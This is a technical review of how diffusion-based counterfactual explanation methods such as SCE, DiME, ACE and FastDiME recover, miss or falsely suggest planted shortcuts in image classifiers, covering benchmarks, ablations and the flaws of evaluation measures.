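The three older methods mostly missed the background, but SCE's result shows that a diffusion counterfactual can recover a cue that fills most of the image. The main differences are that SCE searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier and forces successive edits to differ. Forcing edits to differ probably explains SCE's diversity of 95.5%, which means that two edits of the same image change almost unrelated attributes. An auditor who saw both edits would learn more than one way to change the classifier's prediction, though only one of them would have to reveal the background cue.

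### The hospital in the tissue

On Camelyon17, SCE flipped both networks on 106 of 200 images (53.0%) and FastDiME on 93 (46.5%), a difference that could be chance. Their dominant rates are nearly equal, at 64.8% and 64.5%. FastDiME produced more counterfactuals than SCE, but 40% of them did not flip the copy, and an auditor with only the edited patches could not easily tell which ones.

DiME flipped the classifier in 93.0% of attempts and flipped both the classifier and a second network in 41.5%, so many of its edits were more than adversarial noise. Yet its dominant rate was 2.1%. If the hospital is the dominant feature, almost none of DiME's edits changed the shortcut, even though many transferred to another network. A high non-adversarial rate therefore does not guarantee that a method recovers the shortcut.

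With only two attributes, SCE's sparsity score of 58.0% means that the smaller change was on average 42% as large as the bigger one. Even the best edits tended to change both the apparent hospital and the apparent diagnosis. Any mistakes by the network that evaluates the edited patches also affect the scores.

### A second run in 2026

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, reimplemented and tuned the same four methods and ran them alongside a new one. The new method keeps SCE's smoothed classifier but uses large pretrained image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, so it doesn't require training a diffusion model for each data set. Their two planted shortcuts were the hospital in Camelyon17 and gender in a set of CelebA faces chosen so that most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men.

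The broad ranking of the methods stayed the same. On the hair task, the non-adversarial rate was 19.5% for DiME, 38.8% for ACE, 68.5% for FastDiME, 98.9% for SCE and 100% for SCE-LITE-HQ. On Camelyon17, SCE reached 95.3% and SCE-LITE-HQ 75.8%, while the three older methods stayed below 50%. FastDiME's rate on Camelyon17 fell from 60.0% in the first benchmark to 36.0%.

Sparsity on Camelyon17 was even less stable. SCE had the highest sparsity of the four methods in the first benchmark (58.0%) and the lowest in the second run (37.6%), while DiME went from the lowest (45.9%) to the highest (65.8%). Small differences in sparsity on this dataset are not worth interpreting.

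Zeid and Bender did not report a dominant rate, so their scores don't measure how often an edit changed the person's gender or the hospital. They added a "non-adversarial flip rate", the share of attempts that flip a smoothed copy of the classifier. For ACE on the hair task this was 67.5%, although only 38.8% of the edits that flipped the classifier also flipped the copy. At least 28.7% of all attempts therefore flipped the copy but not the classifier, which makes the copy a poor stand-in for the classifier, at least on ACE's edits.

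Zeid and Bender also show high-resolution edits in which SCE-LITE-HQ changes a person's eye color as well as their hair color to flip a blond-hair classifier's prediction. They count this as finding a hidden cue that FastDiME missed at lower resolution. But eye color was not a planted shortcut, and they don't report changing the eyes alone to see whether the classifier responded. The generator may simply have learned that blue eyes and blond hair often go together, in which case the edit wrongly suggests that the classifier uses eye color.

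### No normal model

Neither benchmark includes a model without a planted shortcut, so neither measures false alarms. A method that changed the background of every Square image, regardless of the classifier, would also get a dominant rate of 100% or more. One could easily add a control to Square by generating images in which the square's brightness is independent of the background's and training a classifier that uses only the square. The test would be whether SCE leaves the background unchanged.

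Indirect evidence suggests that SCE would pass. Its sparsity of 95.4% on the biased Square images means that each edit changed mostly one of the four numbers, so the diffusion model trained on those images had not simply learned to change the brightness of the square and its background together. This result doesn't show which number SCE would change for a classifier that ignored the background.

The researchers who built the benchmark also built SCE. They chose the data sets, defined the measures and ran the competing methods, and one of them is an author of the second run. The non-adversarial rate may also favor SCE. SCE searches for edits on a distilled copy of the classifier, and the rate is measured by testing those edits on another distilled copy. The two copies have different weights, but edits found on one may transfer more easily to the other than edits found on the original classifier.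 In the 2026 run, Zeid and Bender trained the checking network much like the search network. But the dominant rate on Square doesn't involve a distilled copy, and SCE has a very large lead there.

On the tagged faces, tag and smile agree in nearly all the training images, so a copy could imitate the original fairly well while relying more on the mouth. A genuine edit to the tag would then fail on the copy and count as adversarial. SCE's score of 100% makes this unlikely for the ResNet-18, unless SCE's edits changed the tag and the mouth together.

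The benchmark also reports no spurious score or group accuracies for its classifiers. On untagged faces, where there is no known answer, Bender and colleagues show SCE changing the prediction from smiling to not smiling in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy makeup and by outlining the face in black without touching the mouth. They interpret these as separate strategies of the classifier. Confirming that would require adding makeup or a dark outline to many other faces and measuring how often the prediction changes.

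### Methods without a planted test

Later methods are generally faster and their edits look cleaner, but most of the papers introducing them include no planted shortcut. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines DiME's edits to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines an image repeatedly at a single noise level. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a compressed version of the image and weakens the classifier's guidance where it conflicts with the generator.

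Two other methods differ more from DiME. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns a direct path between noise and images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, which builds a predictor of named concepts, such as "smiling", into the diffusion model.

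| Method | Test images and tasks | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | Faces (smile, age), street scenes (drive on or slow down), pairs of similar animals | None |
| FiRe | Faces (smile, age), chest X-rays (pacemaker) | None; the pacemaker is the target of the edit |
| CLEAR | Faces (smile, age), pairs of similar animals | None |
| LeapFactual | Handwritten digits, galaxies, faces (smile) | None |
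| C-VCE | Faces (smile, beard) | None |

Zeng and colleagues call FiRe's X-ray task "shortcut removal". Following Weng and colleagues, they deliberately edit a suspected shortcut, in this case a pacemaker. FiRe and FastDiME removed the pacemaker in 100% of attempts, and DiME removed it in 97.7%. These results show that the methods can remove an object they target, but not that they would reveal a pacemaker as the hidden basis of a diagnosis.

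The face and animal tests mostly measure realism, similarity to the original and flip rate. MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR flip nearly every face classifier they are tested on. DiME also had a high flip rate on the tagged faces, but about seven out of eight of its flips failed on the copy. An edit too faint to see would also do well on several of these measures, because it would keep a face recognizable and leave its other attributes alone.

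Some of the measures would even penalize a counterfactual for exposing a shortcut. One counts how many attributes change besides the target, and a lower count is better. On the CelebA smile task, FiRe changes 1.71 such attributes, compared with 3.72 for DiME. That is an improvement if the classifier really uses the mouth. But if a blond-hair classifier relies on gender, a counterfactual would reveal this by changing makeup or adding a beard, and each of those changes would worsen its score.

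The masks in these methods could also hide a shortcut. FiRe allows visible changes only in the most salient part of the image, which Zeng and colleagues set to 5% of the pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers, plus a small margin. It also keeps only the largest connected region. These settings suit a class feature whose size the experimenter already knows. They rule out an edit to the whole background of a Square image, and FiRe would discard an edit to a tag in the corner if the salient region around the mouth were larger. Guo and colleagues point out that MaskDiME's edits agree with a saliency map of the classifier, but this is not an independent check because they build the mask from the classifier's gradients.

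LeapFactual has an optional step that pushes an edit beyond the classifier's own boundary, until the image looks like a typical member of the target class. Cao and colleagues suggest that these images could help identify shortcut learning, but leave this for future work. The extra step might also hinder an audit. If a bolder tag is enough to make a classifier predict a smile, adding a real smile as well would make the tag harder to notice.

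The experiments on C-VCE come closest to a test with correlated features. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of attempts and an older diffusion method in 74.8%. When the target was "male", C-VCE often removed makeup but kept long hair, because makeup is more strongly linked to gender than long hair is in the training photographs. Oueslati and colleagues present this behavior as faithful to the data, and it does avoid implausible pictures. But in a planted set, the rare combinations separate the cue from the class, so a generator that avoids them can't show how the classifier would respond to them.

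The newest method from the SCE group has a better record. In their 2026 paper on edits along learned directions, Bender and colleagues apply the measures from their earlier benchmark to three data sets. They use an older diffusion autoencoder in place of LeapFactual and two similar methods, which they did not run, arguing that all of them produce only one direction of change per classifier.

In the same paper, Bender and colleagues audit a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary photographs. They took a published dictionary of 6,144 visual features and ranked them by how many edits along each one flipped the classifier and demonstrably changed the intended feature. Features of the car body ranked first, followed by rail tracks, with 40 such flips, and then graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already independently reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight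 cars, but the rail tracks were a new finding. The edited images also showed that the feature automatically labeled "tracks" represents a central view down a receding line rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

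## What has been shown on Waterbirds and colored digits?

There seems to be no published test of diffusion counterfactuals on a classifier trained on Waterbirds or colored MNIST, although researchers routinely use both to test methods for repairing classifiers. The 2026 paper in which Bender and colleagues edit images along learned directions covers six data sets. The closest to Waterbirds is a task of telling crocodiles from lizards, with the animals' surroundings as the cue. An earlier version of that work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), used only Square and CelebA's blond-hair task. *CounterFlow* (2026) makes counterfactuals of handwritten digits with flow matching, but the digits have no planted color.

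Two other papers with colored digits use the word "counterfactual" in a different sense, and neither explains a classifier. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) starts from a known causal description of each digit's thickness, slant and hue, and uses a diffusion model to draw what the digit would have looked like if one of these had been different. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) takes ones and sixes whose color is tied to the digit, and estimates what each digit's images would look like without that tie.

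The remaining evidence comes from saliency maps, from edits made without a diffusion model, and from diffusion images made for other purposes.

### Where and what on a colored digit

When the color is on the digit itself, a heatmap highlights the same pixels whether the classifier uses color or shape. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) gives an example from a version of colored MNIST in which each digit has its own color during training and the test set shuffles or reverses the pairing. A small network classified 100% of the training images correctly and 23% of the test images. It classified a zero in the color of the nines as a nine, and Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, highlighted the zero. Someone who saw only this heatmap might conclude that the network had used the digit's shape and mistaken it for a nine.

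Clustering many heatmaps can do better. It did for the red and white zeros of Delzer and Bender, who explain that heatmaps computed for a network's deeper layers can separate cues that overlap in the picture. People can't read those heatmaps directly, though, so someone still has to look at the images in each cluster and notice that one cluster is red.

A counterfactual could in principle show with a single pair of images whether a network relies on color. If it does, a search that has to turn Stammer and colleagues' "nine" into a "zero" should change the digit's color and leave its shape alone.

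Good results on Square don't guarantee that SCE would work on colored digits. According to Bender and colleagues, the steps that keep SCE's edits sparse and diverse work only for features in different parts of the image. A digit's shape and color occupy the same part, unlike the square and its background.

Which version of the colored digits is used would also matter. In Stammer and colleagues' version, the training images include no zeros in the nines' color, so a diffusion model trained on them might redraw the shape whenever it changed the color. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is more suitable because its random label flips leave between 30% and 35% of the training digits with the color that usually goes with the other class of shapes.

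### Counterfactual frequency tables

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, tested a different kind of counterfactual on digits with colored backgrounds. Their method divides an image into named segments, such as "grass" or "watermark", edits one segment at a time, and records whether the predicted class changes. It then adds up the changes over many images:

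CoF(l) = number of segments named l whose editing changes the predicted class

The tables give these counts as percentages. For each test, the experimenter chooses a blur, a change of color or a newly generated filling as the edit.

For the digits, Hinns and Martens gave each of the ten classes a color and painted the black background of its images in that color. A small network soon reached almost 100% accuracy on both the training and the test images, which shared the shortcut. A fixed rule took the most common pixel value to be the background, and the edit repainted it in the next class's color. This test used no diffusion model. The table of results lists "background" at 100% for every class.

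That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule finds only one segment in each image. If the percentage is a share of all the counterfactuals found, as in the paper's introductory example, it would be 100% even if very few images had changed class. The example images are more convincing, since the predicted class shifts by one when the color does. But Hinns and Martens already knew that the background color was the cue, and they didn't run the test on a normal model.

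Their experiment with horses and zebras is harder. They put watermarks on 10% of the horse images, trained a classifier to tell the two animals apart, and used a segmentation model to detect the watermarks. They filled in the detected watermarks with a generative model and blurred other segments. Removing a watermark changed the class in only 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees and 4.6% for blurring grass, partly because watermarks were rare. Among images that contained the segment, watermarks ranked first at 24.5%, just ahead of banners at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%. An auditor who didn't know about the watermarks would have had little reason to suspect them more than the banners. The rates also aren't quite comparable, since filling in a segment and blurring it can affect a classifier differently.

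### Discovering a cue and testing a named one

Hinns and Martens had to tell the segmentation model to look for watermarks, so they tested a cue they had named in advance, as Weng and colleagues did with pacemakers. A search that discovers cues must work from the image, the classifier and the target class alone.

Text-guided image generators have made the first kind of test easy. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens used Stable Diffusion to replace the water in photographs of rowing boats with grass. This changed the prediction of a standard ImageNet classifier for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. The classifier probably uses the water, but the generator sometimes altered the rowers' faces or wrote text on the grass, which could account for some of the changed predictions.

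*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does something similar with Waterbirds. It keeps the bird and has a generator fill in the rest of the image from four fixed descriptions: a calm ocean, a misty lake, rocky mountains and a forest floor. The paper uses these images as training data, but running a classifier on them would also give something close to Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score. The generator would produce the same four scenes for a classifier that ignored backgrounds, so the images provide no information about a classifier until it is run on them.

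### What recovery would look like on Waterbirds

Suppose a classifier relies on the background and labels a duck on a lake as a waterbird. A counterfactual that recovers this shortcut would turn the lake into a forest and leave the duck unchanged. For a classifier without the shortcut, the counterfactual should keep the lake and give the duck the beak, feet or plumage of a landbird.

The first edit is difficult partly because the background fills most of the picture. Any method that penalizes large changes will heavily penalize replacing it, and may penalize altering the bird less. The images are also composites, so a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs might smooth the cut-out edges of the bird while changing the scene, and a classifier trained on composites might react to the smoothing.

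A diffusion model trained on Waterbirds itself would have learned the edges, but the training set contains few of the required combinations, with only 56 waterbirds on land and, going by the set's percentages, roughly 180 landbirds on water. The model might turn the duck into a sparrow while turning the lake into a forest, and the viewer couldn't tell which change had altered the classifier's prediction. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) raises a related concern that a diffusion model and a classifier both trained on ImageNet could learn similar shortcuts.

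On Waterbirds, classifiers' accuracy was only weakly related to how well their saliency maps focused on the right region, even though the bird and the background occupy different pixels, which might make heatmaps more useful than on colored digits. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) found that focus accounted for 8% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.08) on test images with the backgrounds switched, and 0.4% on images with the usual backgrounds.

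### Edits made without a diffusion model

The closest published evidence on Waterbirds is in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023), which makes counterfactuals with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Without singling out the background, the method shifts the code against the gradient of the classifier's score until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.

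To find out what had changed, Cohen and colleagues ran two further classifiers on the edited images, one trained to recognize water and one to recognize land. They calculated:

relative change = change in the background classifier's output / change in the bird classifier's output

A relative change of 1 means that both outputs move together, 0 means that the background classifier's output doesn't change, and −1 means that it moves in the opposite direction. In a test on a face, adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to that of a smile classifier planted a cue. This raised the relative change for eyebrows from 0.01 to 0.97, so the measure can detect a strong planted cue.

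The experiment compared an ordinary classifier with two trained to resist shortcuts, using 4,097 Waterbirds test images. GroupDRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, focuses training on the group with the worst results. JTT ("just train twice") gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random waterbird a higher score than a random landbird.

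| Training method | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

When an edit lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 0.6, the water classifier's output fell by about 0.21 on average. For GroupDRO, it fell by about 0.15. As expected, the classifiers with larger relative changes also have lower AUCs. But the gap is small, and GroupDRO's value is far from zero. One possible reason is that the water classifier responds partly to birds, which it could have learned if its training images showed mostly waterbirds on water. An edit to the bird alone would then be measured as a change in the background.

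The ordinary classifier may not have relied very heavily on the shortcut either. Cohen and colleagues say they ran their classification tests on images where the cue and the class disagree. A classifier that used only the background would have an AUC near 0 on such images, so one with an AUC of 0.69 must also have used the bird.

The edited pictures are hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues say that features were difficult to change with their autoencoder, which was trained on a broad collection of photographs. In the example they enlarge, the visible changes for the GroupDRO model are smaller nostrils and brighter colors on a mallard's head. From this one image, they guess that the classifier may associate large nostrils with waterbirds, because many of the waterbirds in the set are seabirds. The evidence about the background comes from the two added classifiers, which the researchers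 trained because they already suspected the background.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, also edited Waterbirds images without a diffusion model. Their search favors changes that are small, affect few pixels and fit an estimate of what the target class looks like. They had to amplify the changes 40 times to make them visible in print. They then trained new networks on the edited images, labeled with the wrong target class, and tested them on unedited ones. Accuracy in the worst group was 76.05%, compared with 64.97% for ordinary training. The edits evidently contain something useful for training, but without amplification a person would see no change in the bird or the scene.

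### Prompts guided by the classifier

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model with feedback from a Waterbirds classifier to produce training images. Their method falls between discovering a cue and testing a named one. The classifier had learned from a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Yeo and colleagues masked the bird so that it couldn't change, and let Stable Diffusion generate the surroundings. Instead of writing a prompt, they adjusted five artificial "words" by gradient descent until the resulting images made the classifier fail.

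With only this feedback, the search found images that the classifier got wrong but that didn't look like birds in ordinary habitats. When a few of these images were added to the training data, they worked about as well as images made with the plain prompt "nature", but they worked worse than the "nature" images when more were added.

Yeo and colleagues then added a second term that pulled the prompts toward written descriptions of the habitats in the test set. With this term, the search produced waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the two combinations missing from the training data. The descriptions were the same for both kinds of bird, so the classifier's errors determined which habitat went with which bird. The feedback therefore did reflect the classifier's reliance on the background.

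Yeo and colleagues had already narrowed the search considerably, with a mask that prevented changes to the bird and descriptions that specified habitats as the thing to vary. The version without descriptions was closer to a real attempt at discovery, but it didn't lead to the land and water scenes. The researchers also didn't try the method on a classifier that ignored the background.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) introduced *DEXTER*, which searches, without using the classifier's training data, for ordinary words that make Stable Diffusion generate images the classifier confidently assigns to one class. For Waterbirds, they used the words to pick out groups of images on which the classifier might do badly, then trained a new classifier to do well on those groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same kind of training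 with the true group labels, so the words must have separated the groups fairly well. But DEXTER generates new images instead of editing existing ones, so a viewer can't compare an original with a version in which the lake has changed and the bird has stayed the same.

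## Why do counterfactuals miss a planted shortcut, or show one the classifier ignores?

A counterfactual depends on the classifier, but also on the search procedure that finds the edit, the restrictions that keep the edit small, and the generator that produces the image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about normal images, or an accident of the optimization. Counterfactuals miss a planted shortcut mainly because of the search and its restrictions, and show one the classifier ignores mainly because of the generator.

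Bender and colleagues give the fullest account of why counterfactuals miss planted shortcuts. They built SCE to fix the faults they saw in ACE, DiME and FastDiME, then removed its parts one at a time to see which mattered.

### Flat stretches in the score

A gradient search changes the image in whichever direction moves the classifier's score fastest. Where the score is flat, the gradient gives no useful direction. Suppose a score depends almost entirely on the brightness of the background. The score is −5 when the brightness is below 0.4, 5 when it is above 0.6, and rises steadily in between. For an image with a background brightness of 0.75, darkening the background slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient for the background is zero even though the background's brightness determines the class. If the score also varies a little with the fine grain of the pixels, the search will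 change the grain instead.

Bender and colleagues report that the older methods get stuck in this way on Square, either on plateaus or in local minima, where every small step makes the score worse. SCE replaces the gradient at each point with an average over the surrounding area:

g = (∇f) * k

Here ∇f is the classifier's gradient, k is a smoothing kernel (the weights used for averaging), and * is convolution. In the example, an even average over brightnesses from 0.55 to 0.95 includes part of the slope, which is 50 and covers an eighth of that range. The averaged gradient is therefore 6.25 instead of zero, and the search starts to darken the background.

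Averaging around every image would be too slow, so SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier. Some training images are blends of two photographs, and the copy is trained to give them blended scores, so its score changes gradually from one class to the other. The training also uses adversarially altered images and less extreme target scores. The search follows the copy's gradient but finishes only when the counterfactual changes the original classifier's decision. The copy could still steer the search toward a feature that matters less to the original.

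*Back to the Feature* (2025) raises this objection to methods that use a second, attack-resistant classifier as a guide. One of them is DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), DVCE compares the gradients of the two classifiers and turns the target's gradient toward the guide's if the angle between them is too large. When the gradients differ strongly, the edit mainly follows the guide. If the target relied on a watermark and the guide didn't, the edit might leave the watermark unchanged. SCE's copy learns from the target's outputs, which makes this mismatch less likely.

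### Realistic edits that fool one network

Denoising removes most adversarial noise, but a realistic image can also be adversarial. A classifier's score may drop for some meaningless combination of skin tone and shadow, and an edit that produces this combination flips the decision without changing the watermark. An auditor might notice no change in the image, or might mistake the shadow for the feature the classifier relies on.

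Smoothing helps here too, because averaging flattens dips narrower than the area being averaged. It preserves broad trends, such as a score that rises from dark backgrounds to light ones.

Smoothing can't replace the diffusion model, though. SCE computes its gradient through the denoising steps, and these steps suppress the parts of the gradient that lead away from realistic images. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model on Square, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and the flip rate from 100% to 48.5%.

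### Cues that are too large to change

All of these methods penalize the distance between the edited image and the original, so changing a large cue adds a large penalty. In an invented example where the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 distance), brightening 80% of the pixels by 0.3 adds 24 times as much penalty as changing 2% of them by 0.5. A search could therefore edit a mouth that barely affects the classifier's score before it edits a background that largely determines the score.

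The ℓ2 distance squares the changes before adding them, so it penalizes many faint changes less, relative to a few strong ones, than ℓ1 does. Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE made broader edits with ℓ2 and more local ones with ℓ1. They leave the choice of distance to the user, but an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know its size.

The amount of noise also limits the size of an edit. A search that starts from a partly noised image uses only the later stages of denoising, when a diffusion model forms local texture more than overall structure, as *Back to the Feature* notes. Adding more noise would allow larger changes, but Jeanneret and colleagues keep the noise low in ACE because denoising could otherwise change the image's class by itself.

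Masks like FiRe's can rule out a large change. ACE's repair stage keeps only the areas where the edit exceeds a threshold, so a faint change across a whole background could disappear. Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME's mask assuming that shortcuts tend to be small and local, like a pacemaker. The method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* selects small regions in advance and removes the background's contribution to the gradient. This should produce tidy edits of the object, but it would probably hide a background shortcut even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

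SCE uses the same ℓ1 penalty and repainting technique as ACE, but it repaints after every step instead of once at the end, so no final repair can undo the flip. Bender and colleagues want edits that change few features, rather than edits that change the pixels as little as possible. If a face is already close to the boundary between smiling and serious, the smallest edit that flips it may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand.

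On Square, the penalty and the constant repainting helped SCE find the background cue, though one might expect them to hinder it. Without them, the dominant rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8%, which means that far fewer edits changed the background. Bender and colleagues don't explain this drop. The search may have spread its changes over several attributes and crossed the decision boundary before the background had changed much.

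### A second strategy

An auditor needs several counterfactuals for each image because any one of them can leave out a cue. ACE and DiME can produce another edit from different random noise, but neither method requires the new edit to change a different feature. Jeanneret and colleagues measured an average perceptual distance between repeated edits of 0.213 for DiME and 0.110 for ACE. They attribute part of DiME's variety to changes in areas that should stay the same, such as the background, although in an audit the background might be the shortcut.

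SCE locks the changes it has already made. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock prevents the second from removing it too, and the sparsity step then allows only one of the other two features to change. SCE also groups the edits from the whole data set by direction and ranks the groups by the size of their average change.

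SCE made one or two counterfactuals per image in its experiments, so it could miss a third strategy. Locks could also mislead an auditor, because once the main cue is locked, the search may flip the decision by exaggerating a feature that seldom matters in ordinary images.

### SCE step by step

The full procedure works as follows:

1. Train the smoothed copy f̂ of the classifier f.
2. Start from the original image (z = x), add noise ε, denoise, and compute the gradient of the copy's score through the denoising steps d.
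3. Take a step of size γ against the gradient: z ← z − γ·∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε).
4. Cancel any part of the step that repeats an earlier counterfactual.
5. Repaint the areas that have barely changed so that they match the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until f(z) falls below a threshold, save the result, and start again from x for the next counterfactual.

Bender and colleagues tested each part by removing it and running SCE on Square. All figures in the table are percentages.

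| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| Without the locks | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

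Smoothing matters most, because without it SCE almost never flips the classifier's prediction, much like ACE on the same images, and its other scores are based on only a handful of edits. The locks contribute little to finding the background, since the dominant rate is still 90.5% without them, but removing them lowers diversity from 95.5% to 7.4%. Diversity is just as low without the sparsity steps. The locks probably depend on those steps, because a first edit that changes everything leaves little for the second to change.

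These results apply to one classifier and to images that four numbers fully describe. Photographs have far more features for the classifier and the diffusion model to respond to, so the relative importance of the parts might be different there.

### How a generator produces a false alarm

Oueslati and colleagues describe guided diffusion with a formula that also shows how a false alarm can arise:

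∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The left side is the direction that makes an image x more typical of class y. On the right, the first term comes from the generator and points toward more likely images, while the second comes from the classifier and points toward class y.

Suppose nearly all smiling faces in the training data have a bold copyright tag, but the classifier uses only the mouth. The classifier's term changes only the mouth. But a smile with a faint tag is rare in the data, so the generator's term may make the tag bolder. The auditor sees both changes and wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the tag.

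Generators that follow text prompts have the same problem. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* warns that a prompt doesn't specify what causes what, so the model falls back on correlations in its training data. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves more generally that a set of images, even with a diagram of which features cause which others, doesn't determine how a particular picture would have looked if one feature had been different.

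An auditor has an easier task because they can run the classifier. If an edit changes both the mouth and the tag, the auditor can make one version with only the new mouth and another with only the new tag, then see which flips the classifier's decision. This is simple for a tag in the corner but much harder for features that overlap.

### Beards and age

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes real photographs in which counterfactuals may show a shortcut the classifier ignores. When ACE edits photographs of young women to make a classifier classify them as old, some of the edited faces have dark patches on the chin. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data.

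They treat the patches as a flaw in the edit. The diffusion model may have added them because it learned that older faces often have beards, in which case the patches don't reveal a shortcut in the classifier. But the classifier may treat a dark chin as a sign of age, in which case ACE has exposed a real shortcut. Running the classifier on photographs of young women with only the chins darkened would help decide between these explanations.

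Their own method, CECAS, would remove the patches in either case. It splits the classifier's internal representation into a part meant to contain the causes of the label and a part meant to contain spurious features. A helper network predicts the label from the spurious part, and CECAS penalizes edits that change this prediction:

minimize L(F(x′); y′) + α·L_S(z, z′)

The first term comes from ACE, which uses it to reach the target class y′ through the diffusion model. In the second, z and z′ are the helper's outputs for the original and edited images, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

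Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on spurious features, but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation. Suppressing those changes may be reasonable for someone who wants advice on how to change a decision, but they are what a shortcut auditor is looking for. The flip rate fell as they raised α, and they infer that many of the flips at lower α had used spurious shortcuts. The fall is only weak evidence for this, because almost any extra restriction makes flips harder to find.

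### Correlation difference

Several checks might show whether a change comes from the classifier or the generator. The oldest for diffusion counterfactuals is the correlation difference (CD), which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced with DiME. They objected to earlier tests that linked two attributes completely, for instance by using data in which every man smiles and no woman does, because real data contain many partial correlations. They also wanted an alternative to counting the attributes an edit changes, because that count penalizes edits that expose a shortcut.

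To compute the CD, a separate network O_a, called the oracle, first detects whether attribute a is present before and after an edit M_q that targets attribute q:

δ_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) − O_a(x)

The result is 1 if the edit adds the attribute, −1 if it removes it, and 0 if nothing changes. Over many images, the changes in q and the changes in a have a correlation, c^M_qa. The CD compares this with the correlation c_qa between the same two attributes in the data set's labels, and adds up the differences:

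CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c^M_qa|

A lower score is supposed to be better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE, an older method without diffusion, scored 2.36.

c_qa describes the data, not the classifier. Suppose that smiling and rosy cheeks have a correlation of 0.4 in the labels, and that the classifier ignores cheeks. An accurate method changes the mouth and leaves the cheeks alone, so c^M_qa is about 0 and the cheeks add 0.4 to the CD. A generator that reddens the cheeks along with adding a smile, just often enough to match the data, adds nothing to the CD, so it scores better even though it shows a change the classifier ignores.

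An experiment on ACE suggests that the generator affects the CD. Jeanneret and colleagues took edits that already flipped a smile classifier and passed them through the diffusion model again, without further guidance from the classifier. The CD improved from 3.05 to 1.68, while the average number of changed attributes stayed almost the same, at 3.48 and 3.43. They conclude that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. Since the classifier had no part in the improvement, an auditor should be careful about treating a better CD as evidence about the classifier.

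Jeanneret and colleagues proposed the CD to stop penalizing methods that reveal correlations. Qiao and colleagues instead describe it as the average number of attributes that an edit changes by accident, and count CECAS's lower score on smiles (2.42, against 2.76 for ACE) as a success. Neither use shows whether the classifier relies on an attribute.

### Passing the edits to other classifiers

Counterfactual alignment, the method that Cohen and colleagues tried on Waterbirds, evaluates an edit made for one classifier by how it changes other classifiers' predictions. On faces, the effects of the edits did not always match the correlations in the data. Being male and having a big nose are strongly correlated in CelebA's labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but edits made for one of these classifiers had little effect on the other. Pointy noses and smiles are only weakly correlated in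 the data, yet the effect was strong. Cohen and colleagues infer that the classifier did not rely on the first correlation and introduced the second link itself.

The second inference is weaker because the face classifiers differ only in their last layer. An edit that exploits a quirk in the shared layers could change several outputs at once without visibly altering the nose or the mouth.

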